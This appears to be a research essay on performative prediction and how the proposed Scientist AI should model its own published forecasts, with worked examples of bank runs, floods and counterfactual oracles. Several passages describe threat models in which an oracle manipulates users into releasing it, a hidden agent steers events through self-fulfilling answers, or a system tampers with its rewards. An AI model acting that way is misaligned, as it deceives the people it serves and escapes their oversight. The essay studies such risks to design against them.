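# Should a Scientist AI Model Its Own Published Answers as Interventions?

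## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and three ways to model them

A prediction is performative when publishing it changes the chance of the event it forecasts. A widely read warning about a bank can start a run on that bank, and a flood warning can get a town to raise its dike in time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the study of the problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would itself set off economic activity, and that the economy therefore could not be forecast with theory and statistics alone. He thought forecasts of natural events did not have this problem. Predictions made by ordinary software can also be performative. A video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A navigation service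 that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers onto that road.

The Scientist AI is a proposed system that would answer questions with probabilities and pursue no goals of its own. Some people would act on its published answers, so its designers have to decide how its model of the world should represent those answers. The model could treat an answer as a cause with effects, predict what would happen if nobody read the answer, or contain no variable for the answer.

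People now have good reason to act on an AI's forecasts, and some reportedly do. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best models roughly level with superforecasters, the people with the strongest measured records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison pits improving AI systems against human scores frozen in 2024, which is a fair complaint about the word "parity". But AI has also done well in live competition. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a cofounder of the forecasting startup Mantic says that customers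 use its system when making trading decisions.

### The Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed the Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to reach goals. They fear that humans could lose control of a very capable agent with a slightly wrong goal. The Scientist AI would only explain and predict, but they argue that it could still help scientists and check the actions that other AI systems propose. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) presented the mathematical version of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

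The system's central component is the Predictor, written Q. It takes a statement y, with optional context x from the user, and returns a probability that y is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an outline from LawZero, the research organisation building the system, gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but of the next stretch of text, and a sentence that someone is very likely to write can still be false.

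To separate facts from claims, the designers label every record in the training data. They label measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as communication acts, which record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat, the record that the page made this claim is true, but the shape of the Earth remains a hypothesis for the Predictor to weigh against all the other records. A newspaper's old forecast of a bank failure would likewise enter the data as something the newspaper printed on a certain day.

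Training pushes Q toward a Bayesian posterior. The designers start from a prior P₀, a spread of probability over causal models of the world that might, for instance, favour models with short descriptions. They then condition it on a fixed dataset of n records, D_n:

P_n(·) = P₀(· | D_n)

Given the prior and the data, P_n assigns a single probability to y in any context x that has nonzero probability. No computer can calculate it exactly, so a neural network, Q, approximates it, and the approximation improves with more computing power. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate hypotheses for Q to average over, but the probabilities still come from Q. In this design, honesty means matching P_n, which can be wrong about the world when the data are thin or the prior is bad.

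The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. Later observations of a published answer's effects can enter a larger dataset for a later run, but they are never used to score the Predictor that gave the answer. This is part of what the designers call consequence-invariant training, in which no training step may favour one Predictor over another because of what its published answers would bring about. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to forecast Brazil's result. He can predict a loss and then throw the game. Rewarding him for accuracy after the fact would reward that trick as well as honest forecasting.

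The Scaffold is explicit, inspectable code that runs around the Predictor. It sends questions to Q and selects which answer, if any, to publish. The published answer has its own symbol, Q̃, because it may differ from what Q computed and because the Scaffold may publish nothing. One of the Scaffold's checks, the Guardrail, has the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without publication, and withholds the answer if publication raises that probability by too much. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. It also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing that number would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the answer.

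Computing Q's answer doesn't change anything outside the computer that matters here, but publishing Q̃ can, because its readers may be the people whose behaviour the question is about.

### Observing a variable and setting it

A low reading on a barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings storms. Suppose storms come on 20 per cent of days, and the needle reads low on 90 per cent of the days before a storm and on 10 per cent of other days. Someone who sees a low reading should put the chance of a storm at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand should leave it at 0.20.

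Causal modelling has a notation for the difference. P(storm | low) is the probability of a storm given that one observes a low reading, and P(storm | do(low)) is the probability given that one sets the reading to low. The do(·) removes the air pressure's influence on the needle, so the needle's position no longer carries any information about the air. The position still has its usual effects, however. If skippers consult the barometer every morning, moving the needle to low will keep their boats in port even on a calm day.

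Forecasters often run into this outside meteorology. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes someone in 2025 asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer may well be yes, because a bad economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and might then persist. But the person probably wanted to know whether a Democratic victory would hurt the economy. That question is about the effect of setting the election result, and an answer based on observing the result leaves it open.

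A published forecast can also be either observed or set. Suppose a well-informed forecaster publishes a 0.9 chance of a run on some bank. To an outsider who only observes the number, it is evidence about the bank, since the forecaster has presumably seen something alarming. If somebody instead sets the published number to 0.9 regardless of what the forecaster believes, it carries no information about the bank's books but still frightens the depositors.

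In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told the teachers of an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who would make remarkable intellectual gains over the next eight months. In fact, they had picked the pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. According to *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023), those pupils gained significantly more IQ points than the others when the researchers tested everyone again. Because the selection was random, the forecast wasn't based on anything about the children, so any effect it had came from the teachers receiving it. Researchers dispute how large such effects usually are, and King and Mertens cite a later review that warns against overstating them.

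### The response function

For a single yes-or-no question, let q be the answer the Scaffold publishes. The response function f(q) is the probability that the event happens if q is published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the same idea as y = R(ŷ), where ŷ is the prediction and y is the outcome it leads to. If nobody pays attention to the answer, the event has the same probability whatever number is published, so f is flat.

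Whether people pay attention to a forecast has little to do with its merit. King and Mertens observe that a prediction can affect something only if somebody finds it credible and relies on it, and they list reputation, herd instinct and the prediction's mere availability among the reasons people do so. A forecasting system with a strong public record will probably face steeper response functions than an obscure one for the same questions.

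The residual is the gap |q − f(q)| between the published number q and the resulting probability f(q). If a forecaster publishes 0.3 and the event then has probability 0.2, the residual is 0.1. An answer with a residual of zero is a fixed point, where q = f(q), so the number is still correct after everybody has read it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a price forecast, which should match the price the market would move to once traders saw the forecast. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern by showing that a fixed point must exist whenever f is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps. Herbert Simon, who was studying election forecasts, separately gave the same answer that year.

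Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones. Because f describes only public predictions, it does not generally determine the probability of the event when no forecast is published. A model must specify that probability separately.

A forecast is self-fulfilling when publishing it makes the forecast event more likely, and self-defeating when publishing it makes the event less likely. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling" in 1948. King and Mertens use it more strictly, for a prediction that comes true because of how people used it. Their definition works for definite claims such as "this pupil will succeed", but it is awkward for probabilities, because one occurrence of an event neither confirms nor refutes a forecast of 0.6. The looser definition, based on likelihood, suits probabilities better.

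The same forecast can make itself true or false, as their example of predictive policing shows. A computer predicts a high crime rate in a neighbourhood on Friday night, and the police send extra patrols. If the crime rate is a count of police reports, the extra officers write more reports and the forecast comes true, perhaps with no change in the amount of crime. If somebody instead measures crime independently of the patrols, and the extra officers deter would-be offenders, the rate falls and the forecast proves false.

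### A bank run and a flood

Two invented cases will serve as tests for the different ways of modelling a published answer.

Depositors at a bank are nervous, and the question is whether there will be a run on it this week. King and Mertens describe bank runs as the classic collective case of self-fulfilling prophecy, because they depend on many people each predicting and each acting. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. With no forecast, the probability of a run is 0.10. If the published answer q is 0.2 or lower, it calms people and the probability f(q) is 0.05. Above 0.2, the probability rises linearly, with f(q) = 1.5q − 0.25, until it reaches 0.95 at q = 0.8, and it stays there for higher answers.

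In the second case, the forecast is the probability that this season's high water will damage a town behind an old dike. The council reinforces the dike only if the published probability is 0.5 or more. Reinforcement lowers the probability of damage from 0.8 to 0.1. If no forecast appears, the council does nothing, so the probability stays at 0.8. Here f drops from 0.8 to 0.1 at q = 0.5, without passing through the values in between.

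| Published answer | Probability of a bank run | Probability of flood damage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

An alarming forecast is self-fulfilling for the bank and self-defeating for the town. A fixed point of the response function is a forecast that would stay correct after it is published, and the bank's function has three while the town's has none.

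### Three questions to put to the Predictor

The first option treats the published answer as an intervention. The Predictor must estimate how probable a run is if the Scaffold publishes 0.3 as the answer to this very question, and do the same for 0.6 or any other value. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes this as the probability of an event "if you were to output q". In symbols, the Predictor estimates Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)), and the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues makes the ability to do this a formal requirement of training. The result is an estimate of the response function, which is a whole curve, so the Scaffold must still pick a number to publish.

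The second option is counterfactual non-publication. The Predictor estimates how probable a run is, supposing that it computes its answer and nobody reads it. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest stipulating that the system's output has no influence on reality, for example because someone deletes it immediately. They also mention a more drastic version, in which the Scientist AI does not exist. Either way, the Predictor returns a single number, which the Scaffold may then show to users in the actual world, who do read it. Before that happens, a second copy of the system can estimate whether showing the number would do harm, without changing it.

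The third option leaves the answer out. The question is how probable a run is this week, and neither the question nor the world model behind it has a variable for the Predictor's answer. Unlike the second option, this one doesn't specify that the answer stays hidden, nor does it specify that the answer goes out. The 2025 paper comes close to this option when it recommends keeping any reference to the AI out of the query. But that recommendation was meant to stop a hidden agent inside the system, if one exists, from working out its situation from the wording of the questions. Where the AI can't be left out entirely, Bengio and colleagues instead stipulate that it is disconnected from its environment.

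## The case for treating published answers as interventions

In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues chose to model the Scientist AI's published answers as interventions. Conditioning the prior on a dataset changes only the system's probabilities, but publishing an answer can change what people do next, so they count it as an action. They hold that an action is best modelled causally, as a variable that somebody sets from outside.

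The world model therefore needs variables for these interventions to set. Each answer that the system could publish has a variable that holds the number in binary to a fixed precision, plus a marker for when the Scaffold publishes nothing. These variables are in the same model as those for rain in Montreal and bank runs, so users can ask about them too.

### What the Predictor has to do

Requirement 3.28 of the paper has two parts. First, the designers must train the Predictor to answer correctly questions of the form

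Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q))

The Predictor estimates how probable y is, given the context x, if the Scaffold publishes q as its answer to whether a is true in context b. The question about y can be the same as the question about a, in which case the Predictor is estimating the response function for its own forecast. The questions can also differ, as when a user asks how publishing a 0.9 chance of a run on one bank would affect the probability of a run on its rival, or of the finance minister resigning.

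The second part limits how the Predictor may improve. The system may update the Predictor using imagined sequences of events in which a published answer has effects, but no signal may flow back through the published answer Q̃ into the Predictor Q.

The nervous bank example shows what this rules out. If the Scaffold publishes 0.5, the probability of a run is 0.5, and no forecast can beat a coin toss. If it publishes 0.95, the probability is 0.95, and the outcome is much easier to predict. Under the logarithmic penalty common in machine learning, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a loss of 0.69 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. A training method that traced the loss back through the published number would therefore favor publishing numbers that frighten depositors. A programmer can block this path with a stop-gradient, an operation that makes the training algorithm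 treat the published number as a constant. Training can then reduce the loss only by improving the estimate of what happens after the Scaffold publishes 0.5. The same rule applies when the system refines an answer at run time, and it is part of the broader requirement of consequence-invariant training.

The paper also limits which probabilities an intervention may change. Adding do(Q̃ = q) to a question may alter the Predictor's assessment of the future but not of the past (Remark 3.29). Definition 3.17 defines the past as the records in the dataset, the causal models themselves, and anything that could have helped to cause a record under some causal model. Everything else, including all the published answers, is the future. To keep the two separate, Bengio and colleagues admit only causal models in which the Predictor's published answers are not among the causes of its own training data.

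In the bank example, last year's losses count as past because they left traces in accounts and newspapers, while next week's queue outside the branch is in the future. Setting the published answer to 0.9 may therefore raise the probability of the queue, but it must not change the probability of the losses. It must also not change the Predictor's uncertainty over which causal model is correct, including how readily depositors panic in general, because imagining a publication provides no new evidence about that.

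The boundary between past and future in Definition 3.17 doesn't quite match calendar time. Suppose a large depositor emptied an account after the dataset closed but before the answer appeared. No record in the dataset can reflect this withdrawal, so the definition places it in the future, and the rule in Remark 3.29 does not protect it. The causal model does protect it, because an intervention can affect only what lies downstream of it, and the designers also exclude models in which a cause comes later than its effect.

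### Why an answer must not count as evidence

A simpler design would tell the Predictor what the Scaffold published and let it update as it would on any other fact. But forecasts are usually evidence about what they forecast, and the training data will contain many examples of this.

Suppose 10 per cent of banks of a certain kind are insolvent. Analysts who have seen the books publish a high forecast of a run for 80 per cent of the insolvent banks and for 10 per cent of the solvent ones. Somebody who observes a high forecast should then put the probability of insolvency at

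(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

Now suppose the Scaffold queries the Predictor about the effect of publishing a high forecast for one of these banks. The forecast is a trial value, chosen without access to the bank's books. If the Predictor conditions on it as though an analyst had published it, the probability of insolvency rises from 0.1 to 0.47, even though there is no new information about the bank. If the Predictor instead uses do() to treat the forecast as an intervention, the probability stays at 0.1.

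The error then spreads to the forecast of the run. If, after a high forecast, depositors run on an insolvent bank with probability 0.9 and on a solvent one with probability 0.5, the correct estimate of the effect of publishing is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.54. Conditioning gives 0.69 because it treats the forecast as bad news about the bank's solvency, which it is not, as well as a cause of fright. Repetition makes the error worse. If the Predictor counted each of its own high forecasts as a fresh report from another analyst, a second would raise the probability of insolvency to 0.88 and a third to 0.98.

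Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that a model that generates data as well as predicting it has to treat the data it generated as interventions and the data it received from outside as observations. Otherwise it takes its own outputs as evidence about hidden facts, an error they call self-delusion. The model can learn from the effects of its outputs but should learn nothing from the outputs themselves.

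Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. A model learns from an expert who always knew where the prize was and always opened that box. When the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it can only pick at random. Suppose it picks box 1. Conditioning on this choice makes the model certain that the prize is in box 1, because the expert would have opened box 1 only if the prize were there. Treating the choice as an intervention leaves the probability at one half.

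Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. One arm paid out 75 per cent of the time and the other four 25 per cent. The model imitated an imperfect expert who pulled the best arm in 60 per cent of rounds. When the model conditioned on its own earlier pulls, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three twenty-round runs. When it treated them as interventions, it pulled the best arm in nearly all of the last five rounds of every run. Three runs are too few to measure the effect, but the case against conditioning rests on the probability calculation rather than the simulation.

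The distinction does not always matter, however. Conditioning and intervening give the same result when the model already observes the hidden fact, and Ortega and colleagues expect little difference when its other observations reveal most of it. A Predictor with the bank's audited accounts in its dataset would lose little by conditioning. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026), a paper from outside Bengio's group, gives another exception. It uses do() only for a system that models its own report as the product of upstream causes, such as its own parameters. A model that contains no causes for its report has nothing upstream to infer from that report.

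The Scientist AI could not rely on either exception. Its dataset would contain many forecasts by people who had information that the dataset lacks, and the accounts are often missing for the questions where a forecast matters most. Its world model is also supposed to cover almost anything people can describe, which presumably includes the computer that produces the answers.

### One correct answer to each question

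The designers could instead have trained the Predictor to return a number that stays correct after publication. But there are three such numbers for the nervous bank, which would have made the training target ambiguous, and none for the town behind the dike, which would have left the Predictor without a target.

In Remark 3.31, Bengio and colleagues explain why their target avoids this. Given the fixed dataset, the posterior has a single value in any context of nonzero probability. The effects of publishing are future variables that the Predictor estimates like any others, so nobody has to solve an equation in which the answer appears on both sides. The probability of a run if the Scaffold publishes 0.30 has one correct value. Every such question about the town also has one correct answer, even though publishing any number there would make that number wrong.

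The Scaffold still has to choose a number to publish. It should look for a value that satisfies q = f(q), using rules that people can read and audit. This is meant to keep the choice out of the trained network, where nobody could inspect how it was made. In the paper's words, performativity is a reason "to be careful about how Q̃ is formed from Q". On this view, performativity gives the Predictor no reason to acquire goals.

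Questions without a do() also have a unique posterior, but it may not be much use. If the Predictor has no information about what the Scaffold will publish, its probability of flood damage is an average over the possible published answers, with weights that depend on the designers' prior over the Predictor's own answers. With equal weight on every number between 0 and 1, the average for the town is 0.45, but the town's actual risk is always either 0.80 or 0.10. The Scaffold therefore needs to use the do() version of any question whose answer readers will act on.

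### What the designers gain

The most obvious advantage is that the forecasts describe the world in which people read them. Heitzig argues that someone who asks a question and reads the answer cannot also be in the situation "assuming I never learn this answer", and could have known that when they asked. If the outcome depends on what this person comes to think, a forecast that assumes they never learn the answer describes the wrong world. Heitzig does not consider the answer's influence on the reader a defect to remove, because people consult a forecaster to be informed and to act differently as a result.

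Fornasiere and colleagues also warn that an estimator that ignores its own influence risks systematic error, which does not cancel out over many forecasts. Suppose a hundred towns like the one behind the old dike each receive a damage forecast of 0.80, which would be right if nobody read it, and each council reinforces its dike. About ten towns suffer damage, although the forecasts implied eighty. More data about rivers would not reduce this error, because the forecasts were already right about the rivers.

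Modelling the intervention would expose this error, but it wouldn't always provide a number to replace 0.80. Bengio and colleagues say that answers satisfying the consistency constraint fit the Predictor's model of the world best and are therefore more accurate, but this applies only where such answers exist. For the hundred towns, the Predictor can at most show the Scaffold that publishing 0.80 leaves a residual of 0.70.

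The second advantage is for safety, and I would guess it mattered more to the designers, because the Guardrail cannot work without it. The Guardrail compares publishing an answer with withholding it. Both are interventions, since withholding an answer is also an action the Scaffold takes.

Conditioning would give dangerously wrong results here. In an invented valley, the river runs high in 10 per cent of seasons. Forecasters issue a warning in 80 per cent of those seasons and in 10 per cent of the others. When the river is high, the probability that somebody drowns is 0.5 without a warning and 0.2 with one. When it is low, nobody drowns.

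| Probability that somebody drowns | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Observing what the forecasters did | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Setting it with do() | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Seasons with warnings are about eight times as deadly as seasons without them, because forecasters issue warnings when the river is high. A Guardrail that relied on the first row would treat warnings as harmful and withhold them. The second row gives the effect of issuing a warning, which cuts the risk by more than half.

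### From hiding the answer to setting it

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues took a different approach, counterfactual non-publication, which they described as a virtual sandbox. A system that answers only for a world it cannot affect should gain nothing from self-fulfilling prophecies, and they hoped this would also prevent it from tampering with its rewards or its code.

They also saw a weakness in it. If the hypothetical contradicts the training data, its probability is zero. A probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined, so any number the system returned would be as valid as any other. Their remedy was the second copy of the system, which checks an answer for harm before anybody sees it. An intervention avoids this problem because a causal model defines the effect of setting a variable even to a value it would never take on its own. The Scaffold can query the effect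 of publishing 0.9 even if the Predictor would never compute 0.9.

The change was under way by March 2026, when Fornasiere and colleagues set out a dilemma in an overview. An estimator that ignores its influence will make systematic errors, but one that takes its influence into account may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling answers. They proposed to ask, during training, only what would happen if the system were to output q, for many values of q, while acknowledging that it might in fact answer differently. They still called these questions counterfactual and traced the idea to earlier work on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. But the system now had to suppose that its answer was q and work out the effect, whereas in 2025 it had to suppose that its answer had no effect. By the summer, this had become Requirement 3.28.

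The stated reasons support the new treatment more than they criticise the old one. Besides citing the risk of systematic error and treating publication as an action, the 2026 paper suggests that safety should come from a different source. Bengio and colleagues write that they were inspired by an earlier proposal to disconnect an AI counterfactually, but that their more fundamental approach is to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. If that training works, the Predictor can estimate the effects of its answers without favouring any of them, and the designers have less reason to keep those effects out of its model. If the training fails, they have given up a safeguard that the 2025 design had.

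The new framework still allows a question close to the old one. The Scaffold can set the published answer to "no prediction", which is how the Guardrail obtains its baseline. The two questions are not quite equivalent, because depositors may draw their own conclusions if they learn that a respected system has declined to give a forecast for their bank, whereas an answer deleted unread gives them nothing to react to.

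### What the specification leaves unfinished

In Remark 3.30, Bengio and colleagues concede that expressions containing do(·) lie outside their formal language. The language contains statements about the world, statements about the published answers, and any combination of these formed with "and" and "not". It can express "the Scaffold publishes 0.9" but not "somebody sets the published answer to 0.9".

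Because of this gap, the definitions do not yet determine the correct answers to the questions on which the Guardrail depends, though the intended meaning is clear enough. The posterior is the training objective's unique minimum only over questions in that language, and Remark 3.31 defines the posterior for the same questions. The questions that Requirement 3.28 concerns are outside the language, and so are the Guardrail's. Yet a later requirement, which the safety argument uses, lists the Guardrail's questions among those that training covers.

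The paper sketches a repair that replaces each intervention with ordinary conditioning on a response variable, which records how the world would react to each possible setting. For the nervous bank, it records which published numbers would set off a run. In 5 per cent of cases the depositors run whatever the forecast, in another 5 per cent they never run, and in the remaining 90 per cent they run once the published number passes some threshold between 0.2 and 0.8. When 0.30 is published, they run in the first 5 per cent of cases and in a further 15 per cent where the threshold is low enough, which gives a probability of 0.20, as before. "These depositors would run at 0.30" is either true or false, so the Predictor can assign it a probability without special notation.

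Statisticians have used response variables for decades, and the sketch looks sound. But to carry it out, the designers would have to make causal mechanisms basic objects of the theory and define the causal models and the language in a single construction that also includes the published answers. They leave this to future work.

Getting the definitions right wouldn't ensure that a trained network estimates these effects well. Fornasiere and colleagues called accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem, and Remark 3.29 makes only untested suggestions, such as adding toy cases of performative prediction to the dataset. Ortega and colleagues described a related difficulty in 2021. Their training method lets the model act and then asks an expert what the right action would have been. A fixed dataset of past behaviour can't provide this feedback, because the expert's hidden information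 shaped the data and the expert is no longer there to ask. They concluded that using such data would require causal models that propose the hidden factors, but left open how to build these models into training. The Scientist AI trains on a fixed dataset, and its designers plan to have it propose hidden causes of this kind, so their design depends on making this remedy work.

Requirement 3.28 has no reported implementation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and experiments that could test those assumptions. Bengio and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work, and they give a list of requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but no finished algorithm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a more recent magazine article, describes a system that researchers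 in Montreal are still building.

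## The case for predicting the world in which the answer stays unpublished

An answer that nobody reads has no effect on the event it is about. If the Predictor forecasts the world in which its answer stays unread, it needs one probability for each question instead of a whole response function, and that probability doesn't depend on which number it computes. The probability is 0.10 for the nervous bank and 0.80 for the town behind the dike. But users want to read the answers, so researchers have looked for ways to make a system answer as if nobody would read it and then let people read the answer.

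### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises a reward. At least one of its possible answers would lead its users to release it from confinement, and release would bring it the highest possible reward, so it will give that answer to any question. If its owners switched it off before anyone read the answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating them, but it would also have no reason to answer well.

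Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

1. Users ask for the value of some quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random device triggers an erasure event, E, with some small probability.
3. If E happens, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle for being close.
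4. If E doesn't happen, the users shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it really expects. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule.

For the bank, let F be 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't, and suppose the device erases one answer in a hundred. When it does, the depositors see no forecast, so a run has probability 0.10 whatever number q the oracle chose. The oracle's expected reward is

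−0.01 × [0.10(1 − q)² + 0.90q²]

which is highest at q = 0.10. In the other 99 cases the depositors read q and react to it, but the reward is zero for every q, so the response function never enters the calculation. If the users instead scored the answers they read, the best answers would be 0.05 and 0.95. Both would earn the same expected score, although the first calms the depositors and the second makes a run almost certain.

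The oracle's reward is already fixed at zero whenever somebody can read its answer, so it gains nothing from an answer that would get it released. This works only if the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scorer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly assume.

The scorer also limits which questions are useful to ask. It checks only the answers that the device erases, and the quality of the answers people read is limited by how well it scores those. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the device erases the answer, because otherwise the scorer has no result to check it against.

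Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a forecast, the companies made between 0 and 25. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased, and its error fell to zero on those episodes but not on published forecasts. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. More training couldn't remove this error, because the scoring rewarded a forecast of 6 rather than 10.5, the forecast that would have been correct when published (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

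### From real erasures to imagined ones

Actually erasing a forecast does harm when the forecast matters. If the device erases the flood forecast, the town gets no warning, and its risk of damage is 0.80 instead of 0.10. Erasures provide data about what happens without a forecast, but later designs erase the forecast only in a model of the world.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the scheme as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It starts with a system that predicts share prices and is rewarded after people have traded on the prediction. One arrow runs from the system's answer to the state of the world, and another from the state of the world to its reward, so the system can earn reward by changing the world. For example, it might predict that a share will be worthless in a week. If enough people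 trust the prediction, the company may go bankrupt, and the system receives full reward for being right.

The diagram for the counterfactual oracle is a twin network, which Balke and Pearl described in 1994 and which contains two copies of the world. In the bank example, both copies have the same accounts, rumours and nervous depositors, but the depositors read the answer only in the actual copy. Only the counterfactual copy has an arrow to the reward, so the answer's effect on the actual world can't change the reward. This removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

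The two copies in a twin network share their background causes, so the network can also represent questions asked in hindsight, such as whether a bank that failed after a warning would have failed without the warning. For a forecast made in advance, the network gives the same probability as erasure by a fair random device.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, showed how to build an oracle that needs no real erasures. The oracle has two models. The first, the learning world, represents its real situation. The oracle uses its observations there to construct the second, the planning world, in which the people who asked the question always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would be most accurate in the planning world, then displays that answer in the real world, where people read it.

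Nobody has to go without an answer, but the system has to predict how people would behave in front of a blank screen, and its records contain no examples of this. Holtman suggests using cases, if the records include any, in which people received an answer to a different question that told them nothing about the current one. Those people were as uninformed about the current question as they would have been in front of a blank screen.

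Bengio and colleagues borrowed the idea in section 3.7.4 of their 2025 paper for a somewhat different reason, since the Scientist AI's training gives no reward for forecasts that come true. They were worried about questions that have several correct answers. If 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 would each be correct once published, even a purely predictive system in effect chooses which of them comes true, and they feared that a hidden agent inside the system could use this freedom to influence events. If the system supposes that someone deletes its answer immediately, there is only one correct answer. The supposition needn't be true, but if it contradicted the data, the conditional probability would be undefined and the system could again choose among answers. A broad prior would rarely rule out an unread answer completely, but a trained network will probably also be unreliable about suppositions that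 are merely very improbable.

The second instance of the system, which checks answers for harm, is useful even when there is no choice of answers, because an answer can do damage without being chosen for its effects. Suppose the depositors at another bank respond to forecasts as those at the first do, but would run with probability 0.70 if no forecast appeared. The first instance answers 0.70, and publishing that raises the probability to 0.80. The second instance can block the answer but can't replace it with a more convenient number. In the 2025 paper's example, the system would withhold a forecast that would influence an election.

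To do this job, the second instance has to predict what happens when people read a particular number. The Predictor would have to make the same prediction under the intervention option. The 2025 design therefore already needed estimates of the answer's effects, but it used them to decide whether to publish a number, not to calculate it. Bengio and colleagues kept a check of this kind in 2026 as the Guardrail, with abstention as its baseline.

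### Who can use a forecast that assumes nobody reads it

Publishing 0.10 for the nervous bank lowers the probability of a run to 0.05, so the forecast is only slightly wrong. Publishing 0.80 for the town prompts the council to reinforce the dike, which lowers the flood risk to 0.10.

The flood forecast is badly wrong as a prediction of what happens after it is published, but publishing it makes the town much safer. Holtman argues that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want a forecast that prevents what it describes. No other policy obviously serves the town better. No number would stay correct after publication, and a compromise forecast of 0.45 would fall below the council's threshold and leave the town with a risk of 0.80.

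Heitzig's objection that such a forecast describes the wrong world is weaker for the council, because the council can still choose to act as it would in that world. It does nothing unless a forecast alarms it, so the probability of damage without a forecast is also the probability of damage if the council reads the forecast and does nothing. The council needs that probability to decide whether to act.

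The same number is much less useful to other readers. Someone considering buying a house behind the dike can't reinforce it herself. She wants to know how likely damage is now that the council has seen the forecast, and that probability is 0.10. An insurer who based premiums on the published figure would overcharge the town eightfold. Depositors likewise want to know what the others will do now that everybody has seen the forecast, but the 0.10 they were given is for a week in which nobody saw a forecast.

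The Scaffold could make the answer honest by labelling it "0.80, supposing that nobody acts on this forecast". But the house-buyer would then have to work out the council's reaction herself, and a capable forecaster could probably do that better.

When forecasts are repeated, the designers also have to specify which answers go unread. Suppose the town gets a new forecast every Monday. The first is 0.80, and the council votes to reinforce the dike but doesn't start work. If the Predictor supposes only that nobody reads the second forecast, the vote stands and the answer is 0.10. The council might read that, conclude that the danger has passed and cancel the work, which would put the risk back at 0.80. If the Predictor instead supposes that nobody has read any of its forecasts, the answer is 0.80 again. But by then its data may record that people read the first forecast, and conditioning on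 a supposition that contradicts the data gives an undefined probability.

### When silence is evidence

People usually have reasons for withholding an answer, and those reasons can be evidence about the question. Suppose the probability of a hazard at a factory is 0.2. The operators have inspected the site, and they withhold the system's answer in 90 per cent of cases when the hazard is present and in 10 per cent when it isn't. If the Predictor conditions on the answer being withheld, it gets

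P(hazard | withheld) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

If it instead treats the withholding as something imposed from outside, it learns nothing from it:

P(hazard | do(withheld)) = 0.2

The numbers are the same as in the barometer example, with the operators' silence in place of the needle. If the Scaffold then publishes the first result, users see a probability more than three times too high. That probability would be wrong even if forecasts had no effect on the hazard, so a technique for avoiding one kind of distortion would have introduced another.

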